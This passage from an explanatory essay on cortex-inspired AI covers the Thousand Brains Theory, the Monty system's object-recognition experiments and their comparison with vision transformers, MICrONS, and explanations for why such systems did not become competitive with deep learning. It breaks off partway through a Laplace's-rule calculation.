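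In the 2004 book, only the higher regions represented whole objects. If even V1 has models of objects, as the Thousand Brains Theory claims, the hierarchy must have a different purpose. Hawkins and his co-authors propose that it combines objects into larger ones. When someone looks at a logo on a cup, a lower region represents the logo while a higher one represents the cup. The two regions link their models one location at a time, which lets them learn a logo that bends in the middle. The theory also holds that the thalamus rotates incoming signals to match the object's reference frame, so that a viewer still recognizes a cup after tilting their head.

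### The evidence for reference frames in the cortex

Some of this is widely accepted. The entorhinal cortex has grid cells, signals about movement reach layer 6 even in V1, and nearly every cortical area that anatomists have examined sends output to motor centres.

The central claim, that every column has a reference frame for objects, is much less secure. Researchers have recorded grid-like activity in several other parts of the cortex. The most relevant result is a 2025 preprint by Yu and colleagues, who found it in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, when people learned how coloured circles were arranged within a larger object. But this doesn't show which layer the activity came from, or that other areas do the same. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no conclusive evidence" for object-centred reference frames in all columns, or for grid cells in layer 6.

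Their account of V1 conflicts with the usual view, in which early visual areas detect simple features and whole objects emerge several stages later. Experimenters can tell from activity in early sensory areas which complex object a person is perceiving, but they often attribute this to feedback from higher areas. Hawkins and his co-authors point to border-ownership cells, which respond to an edge according to which side of it the object is on, and do so too quickly for feedback alone to explain. This is a fair point, but signaling which side of an edge an object is on requires much less than a model of the object.

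The proposal about the thalamus is also unorthodox. In the standard account, a relay cell passes on the signal from one cell in the retina. For the theory to work, the relay cell must switch between signals from several retinal cells, depending on how the object is turned. Anatomists have found that many relay cells receive connections from several retinal cells, although they seem to pass on signals from only one.

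Like the memory-prediction framework, the theory is hard to refute. Hawkins and his co-authors say that a failure to find grid-like cells would not disprove their main conjectures, because the cortex might build reference frames in another way. They also give reasons an experiment might miss such cells. The cells should be in deep layers, three-dimensional grids don't look like the familiar flat ones, and the animal has to be exploring an object it already knows well. Each reason is sensible, but together they could explain away many negative results.

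They also make a sharper prediction about border-ownership cells. If such a cell responds to an edge of a familiar object, it should keep firing when the experimenters turn the object, even though the edge now falls on the retina at a different angle. If the same cell is responding to only a striped pattern, it should stop firing when the angle changes.

### How Monty stores and recognises an object

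Monty, named after Mountcastle, is the first software built on the theory. Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024) say in *The Thousand Brains Project* that the software can depart from neuroscience wherever an engineering solution works better. Monty has no simulated neurons, and it stores objects as points in ordinary three-dimensional coordinates. Its results can therefore support the idea of learning objects through movement, but they provide almost no evidence about grid cells or cortical layers.

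The system has sensor modules, learning modules and a motor system. A learning module corresponds to a cortical column. All the parts communicate in one format, the Cortical Messaging Protocol, in which every message contains a location, an orientation and optional features such as colour. A learning module can process a message in the same way whether it came from a camera, a touch sensor or another learning module.

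*Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which the sensor is a simulated camera that measures depth as well as colour. The camera captures a zoomed-in patch of 64 × 64 pixels, but the sensor module reports only the location, surface orientation, curvature and colour at the patch's central point.

During training, the experimenters give Monty the object's identity and orientation. Monty moves the sensor over the surface and stores what it senses at each location, skipping observations nearly the same as ones already stored. It can store a point from a single observation without altering anything else in memory.

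To recognise an object, a learning module keeps a long list of hypotheses, each made up of an object, a rotation R, a location x on the object and an evidence score. When the sensor moves by v, the module updates each location by

x_new = x_old + R⁻¹v,

where R⁻¹ converts the movement into the object's own coordinates. It then compares what it senses with what the model has stored near the new location. A good match raises the score. A surface facing the wrong way lowers it, but a wrong colour never does.

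If the model has a patch of a mug's handle facing right and the sensor finds a similar patch facing up, the module can calculate how the mug could have turned, without trying every possible rotation. This lets Monty recognise objects at angles it has never seen, although a single patch usually leaves more than one possible rotation.

### Recognising a mug

A simplified two-dimensional episode, with invented measurements, shows why movement helps. Coordinates are in centimetres to the right of the object's centre and above its base. The object is an upright mug, 8 cm wide and 10 cm tall, with a handle whose outer edge is at (7, 6). The sensor lands on the handle and detects a curved red surface facing right. This fits a mug either way up, and might also fit the side of a bowl or a soup can. The sensor then moves 3 cm left and 4 cm up and detects a narrow edge facing upwards.

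| Hypothesis | First location | Movement in the object's coordinates | New location | What the model has there | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, upright | (7, 6) | (−3, +4) | (4, 10) | The rim, facing up | Rises |
| Mug, upside down | (7, 6) | (−3, −4) | (4, 2) | The outer wall, facing sideways | Falls |
| Bowl | (8, 4) | (−3, +4) | (5, 8) | Nothing (above the bowl) | Falls |
| Soup can | (3, 4) | (−3, +4) | (0, 8) | Nothing (inside the can) | Falls |

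The real system works in three dimensions with thousands of hypotheses. It stops when the best hypothesis leads all the others by a set margin, or after 500 steps. If several rotations of one object remain tied for long enough, Monty reports that the object is symmetrical. For example, a plain can looks the same however far it turns around its axis.

A learning module can also choose where to look next. It lines up its two best hypotheses and sends the sensor to the point where they differ most. If the hypotheses are a mug and a can, that point is on the mug's handle.

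Voting uses nearly the same calculation, with the offset between two sensors in place of a movement. If one sensor is on the handle and another is 3 cm to the left and 4 cm higher, the first module's hypothesis of an upright mug implies that the second sensor is on the rim. The second module raises its score for any hypothesis that agrees. Two modules that have each found part of a mug therefore reinforce each other only if the parts are correctly positioned relative to each other.

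In the experiments, adding modules sharply reduced the number of steps and left accuracy about the same. Voting may not explain all of the reduction. The system stopped as soon as any two modules had reached a conclusion, and with more modules, two of them are likely to finish early even if they don't communicate. Running the same modules with voting switched off would separate the two effects.

### How accurate Monty was

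Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on 77 household objects from YCB, a collection other researchers had assembled for work on robot manipulation. Each object appeared alone in a simulator. Monty learned it from 14 angles, based on the six faces and eight corners of a cube, and then had to identify both the object and its rotation. Random guessing would identify the correct object 1.3% of the time.

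| Test condition | Correct object | Median rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Angles used in training | 98.6% | 0° |
| Training angles, with sensor noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New random angles | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New angles and noise | 88.1% | 6° |
| New angles and noise, with every surface bright blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The noise included random errors of about 2 mm in every location, and Monty had trained without any noise. These are good results for a system with so little training data. The reported rotation errors are slightly too low, because they cover only the objects Monty identified correctly. When Monty classified an object as symmetrical, the researchers also scored whichever of its tied rotations was closest to the true one. This seems reasonable, because they checked that the tied rotations produced nearly identical shapes.

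Leadholm and colleagues emphasise that Monty recognises objects by overall shape, as people do, whereas deep networks often rely on texture. When Monty explored ten of the objects, its evidence scores grouped them into cutlery, boxes and cups. But the preference for shape is partly built in, since the designers let a mismatch in surface orientation, but not in colour, count against a hypothesis. Colour still affected recognition, and accuracy fell by 15 percentage points when everything was turned blue.

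The researchers also tested a finger-like sensor that could move around a whole object, following its edges and curves. With noise and new angles, the system identified 95.6% of objects. Letting the learning module choose some of the sensor's movements raised this to 96.4% and reduced the typical number of steps from 30 to 28. Choosing movements this way is the part of the system that most resembles deliberate thought. The gain from it was small, but the researchers expect it to matter more on harder tasks.

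### The comparison with vision transformers

For comparison, Leadholm and colleagues used vision transformers, deep networks that divide an image into small squares and learn how the squares relate. One version started with random weights, and another had already been trained on 14 million labelled photographs.

After seeing each object from a single angle, Monty identified about 50% of objects at new angles, compared with about 30% for the network that started from scratch. With eight angles, or 616 views in all, Monty reached 88%. The pre-trained network learned to identify the objects about as quickly as Monty, but it was much worse at estimating their rotation. Monty's rotation error at eight angles still averaged 46°, so it often identified an object correctly but got its rotation wrong.

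The second comparison tested continual learning. The systems learned the 77 objects one after another, without returning to earlier ones. Monty's accuracy declined only slightly as the number of objects grew. The pre-trained network forgot most of what it had learned, as ordinary networks tend to.

The third was about computation. Monty needed about 528 million times fewer arithmetic operations to train than the pre-trained network, and several orders of magnitude fewer than the one trained from scratch. It also compared well during recognition.

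The researchers tried harder to make this comparison fair than Numenta had with its LSTM. They gave the networks depth images, as Monty had, and trained them on the same rotation labels. They also tuned the networks' settings extensively and, for these tests, prevented Monty from moving around the objects or choosing its own movements.

Monty still had a large advantage in the form of its input. Its sensor module converted depth into exact positions and surface orientations before any learning, and its learning module already had the formulas for rotating an object in space. The networks had to learn geometry from 1,078 images. Pre-training didn't help much with this, because the photographs had no depth channel. The researchers also trained the networks without data augmentation, the standard practice of adding altered copies of the training images, because they wanted both systems to have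 the same data. That makes the comparison stricter, but it also removes an easy remedy that almost anyone using such a network would apply.

A fairer comparison would be with a robotics method that also starts from three-dimensional points. Leadholm and colleagues say that Monty resembles a particle filter, a technique that robots use to work out where they are by keeping many guesses and updating them as they move. Researchers had already used particle filters to recognise objects, including with a humanoid robot in 2014. Monty adds voting, full three-dimensional locations and a way to calculate rotations directly. But an engineer could have designed most of this without a theory of the cortex, and the experiments don't show how much the additions improve on earlier methods.

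The result on forgetting is also less surprising than it looks, because the experimenters tell Monty when an object is new and Monty stores it separately, so later learning can't overwrite it. A pre-trained network with fixed weights could avoid forgetting in a similar way by storing its output for each training image and matching each new image to the closest stored output. Leadholm and colleagues answer a related objection, that Monty's memory keeps growing, by pointing out that Monty ended with about 4 million stored values, compared with the network's 86 million.

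The figure of 528 million includes all of the network's pre-training, which its developers ran only once and which also prepared it for many other tasks. Monty's 4 million values are useful only for recognising these 77 objects. Monty also learned particular objects rather than categories. The test covered recognising the same mug from a new angle, but not recognising a mug it had never seen.

Leadholm and colleagues show that a program with built-in knowledge of three-dimensional space can learn the shapes of rigid objects from very little data. This result is similar to RCN's with letters. The researchers say they were not trying to prove Monty superior to all other learning systems.

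### What the project claims and what it has yet to show

The project's aims go far beyond household objects. Clay and colleagues write that a thousand-brains system should eventually have any capability that the human neocortex has, including planning, language and understanding other people's minds. They expect reference frames to work for abstract ideas as well as for objects, so that a concept in mathematics would have a location in some space. They leave multiplying very large numbers to calculators and predicting protein structures to deep learning, though Hawkins had hoped in 2004 that cortex-like machines would do the latter.

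Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge that in 2025 they had tested Monty only on recognising single objects in a simulator. They had not tested it on objects that move or change shape, objects made of other objects, or actions that change the world. Monty can in principle learn without labels, but they did not evaluate this. The computation Monty needs for recognition grows in proportion to the number of objects it has learned. For the 21,000 categories in the network's pre-training set, it would need about 270 times as much computation as for 77 objects, even if one model per category were enough. The researchers hope to reduce this by merging models and reusing parts.

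This also limits what can be concluded from the results about credit assignment. Monty learns without backpropagation, but its designers chose the features and the experimenters supplied the object's name and rotation. The system had no hidden layers of representation to discover. Finding useful representations without that help is harder, and a system learning language would have to do it because nobody can supply the coordinates.

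### The project in 2026

The non-profit Thousand Brains Project remains small. The NonProfit Times reported that it started with seven full-time employees under its executive director, Viviane Clay. The theory paper, which Hawkins and his co-authors revised in August 2026, acknowledges funding from the Gates Foundation, a South Korean government research programme and Numenta.

Work on Monty has begun to move beyond simulated household objects. The Thousand Brains Project's *2025/12* (2025), a history of Monty, covers real-world testing, a robot hackathon and work on medical ultrasound. Ultrasound suits Monty quite well, because an operator has to move a probe over the body to find out what is underneath. According to the project's *2026/04* (2026), a quarterly review, the team had finished the code repository for the ultrasound work and built a sensor module for flat images. It also had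 a working prototype that connects Monty to MuJoCo, a simulator used in robotics, and had improved how the system models objects made of parts.

These are signs of steady development, but they are not test results. The 2025 experiments are still the main quantitative evidence, and the project doesn't seem to have published comparable scores for ultrasound or robots. The theory paper's August 2026 revision still describes the proposals about objects made of parts as untested in computational models. It is also unclear whether anyone outside the project has repeated the 2025 results.

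The Thousand Brains Project released Monty under a licence that lets anyone use and change it, along with the code for the experiments, so outsiders can at least try to repeat them. Vicarious kept its CAPTCHA method private for four years, but Numenta had released code for the second HTM, so the project's openness partly continues Numenta's practice. The project has added a more careful baseline and a clearer list of what its system can't do.

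The next convincing result would be on a test that someone outside the project designed. Robotics researchers have public benchmarks for finding objects and their orientations in cluttered real scenes, and some of these benchmarks use YCB objects. If Monty matched the best depth-based methods there, it would be competitive in one field. To show that it scales, it would also have to learn thousands of objects without a proportional rise in computation, for example by reusing a learned model of a wheel when it learns a new bicycle.

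Even that would only be success at recognising objects. The theory claims that the same learning module can handle any kind of knowledge. The most informative experiment would therefore be to apply the module that learned mugs, with its learning procedure unchanged, to something without an obvious shape, such as the grammar of a simple language.

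## Why these systems did not become competitive

The four main systems worked on different principles. Each did well on a narrow kind of task, usually with little training data, but none went on to match the best methods on a growing range of tasks.

| System | Principle claimed | Best result | Who chose the test | What people built in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First HTM | Patterns that follow one another have the same cause | Slightly ahead of a 1998 convolutional network on handwritten digits | An outside researcher | The tree of nodes, the patch sizes and the training movements | Numenta replaced it in 2010 |
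| Second HTM | Cells predict the next input from sparse patterns of activity | Adapted faster than an LSTM to a sudden change in taxi demand | Numenta | An encoder for each type of data | Numenta moved to deep learning |
| RCN | The cortex explains an image as contours and surfaces | Read text in photographs better than deep networks, with far less data | Vicarious, from public benchmarks | Edge filters, pools and rules for joining contours | Intrinsic bought the business in 2022 |
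| Monty | Columns learn whole objects through movement and then vote | Identified 93% of 77 household objects from new angles | The project, with a public set of objects | Surface measurements, coordinates and formulas for rotation | Still in development |

Of these systems, only the first HTM got its best result on a test that someone outside the project had chosen. A good explanation has to cover the early successes as well as the failure to build on them. There are at least five proposed explanations.

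### The neuroscience was too incomplete

One explanation is that the companies started too early. When Hawkins and George built their theories, nobody had mapped the full wiring of even a small block of cortex together with the activity of its cells. They had to guess how the circuit worked, and George fit two quite different algorithms to the same six layers. On this account, better data would have shown them which algorithm was right.

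The US government paid for something close to a test of this. In January 2016 IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, started a five-year, $100 million programme called MICrONS. According to its web page, *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)*, the programme aimed to "revolutionize machine learning by reverse-engineering the algorithms of the brain". Its goals included learning from a single example, grouping unlabelled data and working out the contents of a scene, all with roughly human proficiency.

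Jacob Vogelstein, who ran the programme, started from an idea close to Mountcastle's. He told Joshua New, in *5 Q's for Dr. Jacob Vogelstein, Program Manager at IARPA*, that the brain might have a "finite library" of circuits that it repeats and combines. Each of these modules was thought to occupy a cubic millimetre, so the researchers planned to record the neurons in a block of that size and then trace their connections. In Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*, Vogelstein said that turning a theory of the brain into working code involves a million or so choices, that programmers were guessing at them, and that measurements from real tissue would rule out most of the options. David Mumford, one of the scientists Hawkins had credited, admired the plan to collect the data but called applying it to artificial networks "a little more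 far out".

In the 1979 article that started Hawkins on his career, Francis Crick gave the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain, together with the firing of all its neurons, as an example of asking for the impossible. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) came close to providing this in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. They recorded about 75,000 neurons in one mouse while it watched videos. Then they cut the tissue into nearly 28,000 slices, photographed them with electron microscopes over six months, and reconstructed more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. People have corrected the automatic tracing for only some of the neurons.

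The main findings in *Nature* were about the brain. For example, neurons that respond to similar things tend to connect to one another, and *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* extends this rule across layers and areas. These papers used machine learning more than they advanced it. Convolutional networks traced the cells, and the deep network in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* learned to predict how the mouse's neurons respond to videos.

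### What reached machine learning

IARPA claimed more than this in *MICrONS*, a summary from January 2022. It said that the programme showed in mid-2019 that an algorithm informed by neuroscience could beat the state of the art, and that the programme ended with pattern-recognition software that handled noise better. The summary doesn't identify the 2019 algorithm. The most likely candidate is the one in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (Li, Brendel and colleagues, 2019), which IARPA funded.

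Li and colleagues showed mice 5,100 photographs and recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex at once. For every pair of photographs they calculated how similar the neurons' responses were. They then trained a convolutional network to classify a different set of small pictures, with a penalty whenever its internal responses to the mouse's photographs had the wrong similarities. The network had to reduce the total

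L = L_task + α · L_similarity,

where L_task is the ordinary classification error, L_similarity measures the mismatch with the mouse, and α sets how much the mismatch counts. With the heaviest noise on the test images, this network got about 50% right, compared with about 20% for an ordinary one. Shuffling the mouse's similarities removed much of the benefit, so the network had picked up something real from the cortex.

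But the gain was limited. Li and colleagues also measured the smallest deliberate change to an image that would fool each network. The mouse data raised it from 0.0025 to 0.0034 on their scale, while the best existing defence, which trains a network on such altered images, reached 0.029. That defence takes a lot of computing and works less well against other kinds of change. The raw recordings were too noisy to give the same gain, so the researchers first had to clean them up with another deep network. They said they did not know which aspects of the mouse's responses had helped. A study with monkeys, *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021), reports a similar gain in robustness, so the effect is probably not specific to mice.

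Two preprints from 2026 use the MICrONS data more directly. In *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026) set the starting weights of small recurrent networks from the correlations between recorded neurons. These networks beat ones with ordinary starting weights on three simple decision tasks. However, some of the comparison networks stayed near chance on two of the tasks, so networks of this size are a weak baseline. Shuffling which neuron received which weights made no significant difference, so the benefit didn't depend on matching each weight to its real neuron.

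Prasanth and Tivnan (2026), in *BioNIC*, restricted a network to the connections found between cells in one cortical column. The network identified the emotion in photographs of faces 59.8% of the time. They call this comparable to conventional models, but they also cite an ordinary network that reached 73% on the same test.

So far, researchers have mostly used the brain data to make small adjustments to networks that learn in the usual way. This may be because the published recordings contain little information about learning. Researchers originally planned to record rodents while they learned visual tasks, but the mouse in the *Nature* papers only watched videos. A map of its connections at one moment doesn't show the rule that produced them. Researchers have also had the full set of results for less than two years, and one cubic millimetre of one mouse's brain may be too little.

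### Neuroscience methods on a chip

Another possibility is that no amount of this kind of data would reveal an algorithm. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on a machine that people already understood completely. They simulated the 3,510-transistor processor from an early Atari games console and treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours.

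Their first experiment imitated brain damage. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, and removing any one of another 1,565 had no effect. Some removals stopped only one game. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that these were "Donkey Kong transistors", but they do general jobs, such as adding numbers, that a particular game happens to depend on.

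Recording the transistors was misleading too. A few were strongly "tuned" to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none controlled brightness directly. When Jonas and Kording analysed the activity of the whole chip together, they found its clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. But they could not have learned from the results that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out. They had the complete wiring diagram, which was good enough for a perfect simulation, but could not use it to explain how the processor works. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, an essay from 2014, makes the same complaint about neuroscience in general, where researchers keep finding effects without a standard theory of the mechanisms behind them.

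Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from microprocessors to brains. They also leave room for an approach like Hawkins's, writing that if the brain is simple enough, a person might guess the right model and confirm it by experiment, without deriving it from data. The idea of a single cortical algorithm assumes that the brain is simple in this way. Twenty years of guesses have neither confirmed that assumption nor ruled it out.

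Gaps in neuroscience convincingly explain why nobody has found the cortex's algorithm, but they don't adequately explain why these systems lost to deep learning, since its developers knew no more about the cortex than Hawkins did. Vicarious and the Thousand Brains Project were also free to depart from biology where it held them back, and they did.

### The systems could not trace their errors

A more specific explanation is that these systems lacked end-to-end credit assignment. Backpropagation adjusts every layer of a deep network to improve the final result, so an extra layer or more training examples can usually improve that result. In a system that trains each part separately, an extra level helps only if the levels below happen to pass on the information it needs.

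This fits the first two systems well. The first HTM lost its small lead over a convolutional network as the number of examples grew. In the second HTM, the component that learned sequences made the taxi forecasts worse, and no error signal could correct it.

Several of the developers themselves turned to methods that improve a single overall measure. Maltoni began experimenting with backpropagation in the first HTM, Numenta eventually adopted it for its sparse networks, and George's clone model also learns by improving one such measure. Their choices are informative because they knew the older systems well and had no reason to favour the competition. Monty's developers are the exception, and they have so far avoided the problem by choosing its features themselves.

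Having a method for credit assignment was not enough for success. Backpropagation dates from the 1960s and was reinvented in the 1970s and again in the 1980s, according to Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, but deep networks still took decades to win wide acceptance. Hooker also points out that the brain seems to learn through local changes that add up to a useful global signal, in ways nobody yet understands well. This is a difficulty for anyone who thinks local learning can't work. If so, the cortex has its own solution to credit assignment, and the theories left it out. Incomplete neuroscience would then partly explain why these systems did not become competitive, because the most important missing fact would be how the cortex learns from its mistakes.

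### Hardware, money and labour

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available computers and not because it is better. Her main example is deep learning, which succeeded only after decades without suitable hardware. Training a deep network mostly involves multiplying big grids of numbers. Ordinary processors were slow at this because all the data had to pass through a narrow channel between processor and memory. GPUs, originally designed for games and animation, were much faster. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another group did the same with a few machines fitted with GPUs.

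Cortex-inspired systems suit GPUs much less well than conventional deep networks do. HTM activates a scattered 2% of its cells and keeps creating and removing individual synapses, while RCN sends messages back and forth around loops. Numenta ran into a similar problem when it tried to speed up sparse networks.

Hooker describes a close parallel in capsule networks, a design from Geoffrey Hinton's group at Google meant to handle rotation and the arrangement of parts better than convolutional networks. Their calculations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's own AI chips. Designing a chip for an unusual method is rarely practical, because each new generation costs $30–80 million and takes two or three years.

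Judging by the documented budgets, a shortage of money seems to have mattered less than a shortage of suitable hardware. Vicarious raised $55 million in its 2012 and 2014 rounds alone. Hooker cites an estimate of just over $12 million for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, so those two rounds would have covered four such runs. This somewhat overstates what Vicarious could have afforded, because the $12 million leaves out salaries and earlier experiments, and the same training would have cost much more in 2014. MICrONS had $100 million, though Vogelstein told MIT Technology Review that much of it went on new technology for collecting data. Numenta and the Thousand Brains Project were smaller, with 20 and seven employees respectively at last count.

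Deep learning's breakthrough was cheap. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin with a convolutional network they had trained on two gaming GPUs. By then Numenta was seven years old and Vicarious was two. Deep learning later attracted far more money and people than all the cortical projects together, but largely because it was already getting better results.

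Hardware can't explain the small tests either. The taxi data would fit on any laptop, and HTM still lost once outsiders had set up the LSTM properly. Monty needs very little computing power, so a lack of it doesn't explain why the system still recognises only single objects. The hardware lottery more plausibly explains why nobody found out what a much larger HTM or RCN could do. Hooker admits this kind of question is hard to answer, because nobody can rerun history with different chips.

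### Computation against built-in knowledge

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, would put less weight on luck. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from seventy years of research that general methods that can use ever more computation do best in the end. Researchers keep building in their own understanding of a problem, which satisfies them and helps at first but later holds the system back. In chess and Go, programs that relied on massive search beat those based on human strategy, and the Go programs also learned from their own games. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

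RCN fits this pattern closely. The knowledge its designers built in let it learn letters from very few examples, but a convolutional network trained on far more data read reCAPTCHA's images more accurately. Sutton advises against building in simple ideas about space, objects and symmetry, which are more or less what Monty's designers built in.

However, the lesson is compatible with the search for a cortical algorithm. Sutton wants researchers to build in "meta-methods" that can discover the world's complexity for themselves, and an algorithm of the kind Mountcastle proposed would be one. He also accepts that modern vision networks have convolution and a few other assumptions built in, so the question is how much structure to supply and of what kind. The second HTM is an awkward case for him because it had little task-specific knowledge apart from its encoders, yet it didn't improve in the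 way deep networks do. Sutton could answer that a method has to scale with computation as well as being general. That is true, but it takes credit assignment to explain why HTM failed to scale.

The lesson also concerns the long run, and people sometimes need an answer before enough data is available. RCN kept working when the spacing between letters changed, while the convolutional network failed. Someone with only a few examples may do better with a system that has built-in knowledge, even if a larger, general system will eventually outperform it.

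### The cortex without the rest of the brain

Perhaps the companies copied the wrong part of the brain, or too little of it. The cortex can learn a model of the world, but an agent also needs a way to decide what is worth learning and how to use that model. MIT Technology Review notes that deeper structures such as the thalamus and the basal ganglia carry out critical control functions, which a map of a piece of cortex would miss. Hunger, fear, curiosity and the reward signals that shape behaviour also depend heavily on regions below the cortex. Hawkins left drives out on purpose and thought this would make his machines safe, but on this argument it would also have left them without a reason to do anything.

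This is a serious objection to the idea that a cortical algorithm alone would give a machine general capability, but it does not explain the results in the table. The deep networks that were better at forecasting taxi demand and reading distorted letters had no drives such as hunger or fear either. Vicarious gave Schema Networks a reward to pursue, but the networks still depended on a ready-made list of objects.

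The lack of a drive explains these cases better if a crude substitute for a drive also counts. Deep networks have one in the error they are trained to reduce, which their designers choose and which determines what is worth learning. The second HTM had nothing like this and learned any transition that occurred often enough. But a goal is useful to a learning system only if the system can determine which connections to change to reach it, so this explanation depends on credit assignment too.

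### Deep learning also borrowed from the brain

The competing approaches also drew on research into brains and animal behavior, so the contest was not one between neuroscience and engineering. Artificial neurons began in the 1940s as simplified models of real ones. Kunihiko Fukushima based the forerunner of convolutional networks on Hubel and Wiesel's work on the visual cortex, and LeCun and others later trained such networks with backpropagation. Hooker describes essays from the 1980s that used evidence from biology to argue that neural networks would need massively parallel hardware. Reinforcement learning, Sutton's field, drew on experiments about how animals learn from rewards. Vogelstein acknowledged in his interview that the networks he wanted to improve already came from a broad understanding of how the brain processes sensory information.

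Some deep-learning researchers started from the same hypothesis as Hawkins. Andrew Ng, who helped found the Google project behind the cat network, has said that the idea of a single learning algorithm revived his hope of real progress in AI. He encountered the idea partly through Hawkins, and was impressed by the experiments that rerouted vision into the auditory cortex. But he and his colleagues built much bigger networks with the learning methods they already had, rather than waiting for neuroscientists to identify the algorithm.

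Ng's example suggests that believing in one algorithm was not the mistake. Current models use much the same training procedure for text, images and sound, which is roughly what an engineer who accepted the hypothesis would hope for, though this does not show whether the cortex works that way. The researchers who borrowed successfully from neuroscience also did so more loosely than Numenta or Vicarious. They took a general idea, such as layers of feature detectors, kept it if it improved their results, and let training settle the details.

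### Which explanations the cases can separate

Two of the explanations predict different things for systems that combine training and built-in knowledge in different ways.

| | One error trains the whole system | No error reaches the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Little knowledge of the task built in | Language models: general capability | Second HTM: less accurate than an LSTM |
| A lot of knowledge built in | Capsule networks: never widely used | RCN and Monty: good results on narrow tasks |

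Built-in knowledge and credit assignment were probably both problems. Built-in knowledge alone doesn't explain why the second HTM did not do better, and credit assignment alone doesn't explain the results of capsule networks, which their designers trained with backpropagation. It is hard to be sure with so few systems in each group, and unsuitable hardware also held capsule networks back.

A cleaner test keeps the network, the data and the computers the same and changes only the learning rule. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018), by Sergey Bartunov and colleagues, including Hinton, did this by comparing backpropagation with several rules that avoid its least brain-like steps. Most of these rules did well on handwritten digits, but they did far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet's photographs. The first HTM also had respectable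 results on small problems and trouble on large ones, but here neither money nor built-in knowledge can explain the difference. The rules still carried some information about the final error back to the lower layers, which neither version of HTM did.

That makes credit assignment the best-supported explanation for the two HTMs. The cause is harder to identify for RCN, which had a great deal of built-in knowledge, no end-to-end training, and calculations poorly suited to GPUs. Nobody has published a version that changes only one of these, so it is unclear which of them kept RCN from progressing beyond letters.

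## What the record says about new claims

Investors are still paying for attempts to learn from the cortex. In June 2026 the start-up Flourish raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). That is five times the budget of MICrONS and about nine times what Vicarious raised in its 2012 and 2014 rounds. Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who played a key role in developing Internet Explorer, founded Flourish in 2025 with Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive. Reardon has already turned neuroscience into a product as co-founder of CTRL-Labs, whose technology lets people control smart glasses with hand gestures through a wristband. The wristband picks up signals on their way to the hand, so it doesn't depend on a theory of the cortex.

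### What Flourish has promised

Unlike Vicarious in 2013 and Hawkins in his 2004 interview, Flourish claims only to be searching for the cortex's algorithm. It plans to run its own neuroscience lab, with electron microscopes, and to use what it learns to build AI models that need much less power. Cortical columns will be one of the lab's main subjects. The company reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years, about the same timeframe Hawkins gave in 2014. Before then, it plans to offer a "model that can learn continuously" on consumer devices, and it is talking to a chipmaker about a processor to run it. It is also working on a memory system meant to reduce the data needed for training.

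Flourish's main comparison is that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy to process information as the human brain. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, and 30 times that is 600 watts, close to the rated power of one such card. So the figure seems to compare one chip with one brain, without accounting for the work each does. A more useful measure would be the energy each system needs to complete the same task equally well. Flourish hopes to cut power use by more than a factor of ten, and outsiders could check that claim quite easily once there is a model to run.

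The plan closely resembles MICrONS. Jacob Vogelstein, who ran MICrONS, later co-founded Catalio, one of the funds that invested in Flourish. Jeff Bezos, who provided about a fifth of the money, had also invested in Vicarious. Another investor, GV, belongs to Alphabet, which took over Vicarious's business and several of its researchers. Bloomberg Law's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported in April that Reardon was a venture partner at Lux Capital, one of the main investors.

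These connections are normal in venture capital, but they make the funding weaker evidence that independent experts think the idea will work. The valuation isn't strong evidence either. Investors who expected Flourish to fail could still value it at $2.5 billion if they thought it had a 5% chance of becoming worth $50 billion and would otherwise be worth nothing (0.05 × $50 billion, ignoring the time they would wait for a return).

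Flourish also has to avoid the main limitation of MICrONS, which recorded little about how the cortex learns. Electron microscopes can't show learning on their own, because they require dead tissue. To find a learning rule, the lab would probably have to record the same synapses in living animals before and after the animals learn something, then use the microscopes to see which cells those synapses join.

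By October 2026 Flourish did not seem to have published a model or any test results. Unconventional AI, another company that Bezos backs, has been quicker to announce progress. It wants to make chips 1,000 times more energy efficient by borrowing concepts from biology, Nellis reported in *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development*. Its founder, Naveen Rao, said the company had expected to spend three years on research, but within a year of its launch had developed one test chip and nearly finished a second, partly by using AI tools. This suggests fast engineering, but doesn't show that the chips are 1,000 times more efficient.

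Either company could succeed without finding a cortical algorithm. Numenta's sparse networks, for example, saved computation while still learning by backpropagation.

### What can be learned from four attempts

A simple way to turn the record into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. It assumes that every success rate p between 0 and 1 is equally likely before any attempts take place. After s successes in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

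P(next succeeds) = ∫ p · pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp / ∫ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp = (s + 1)/(n + 2),

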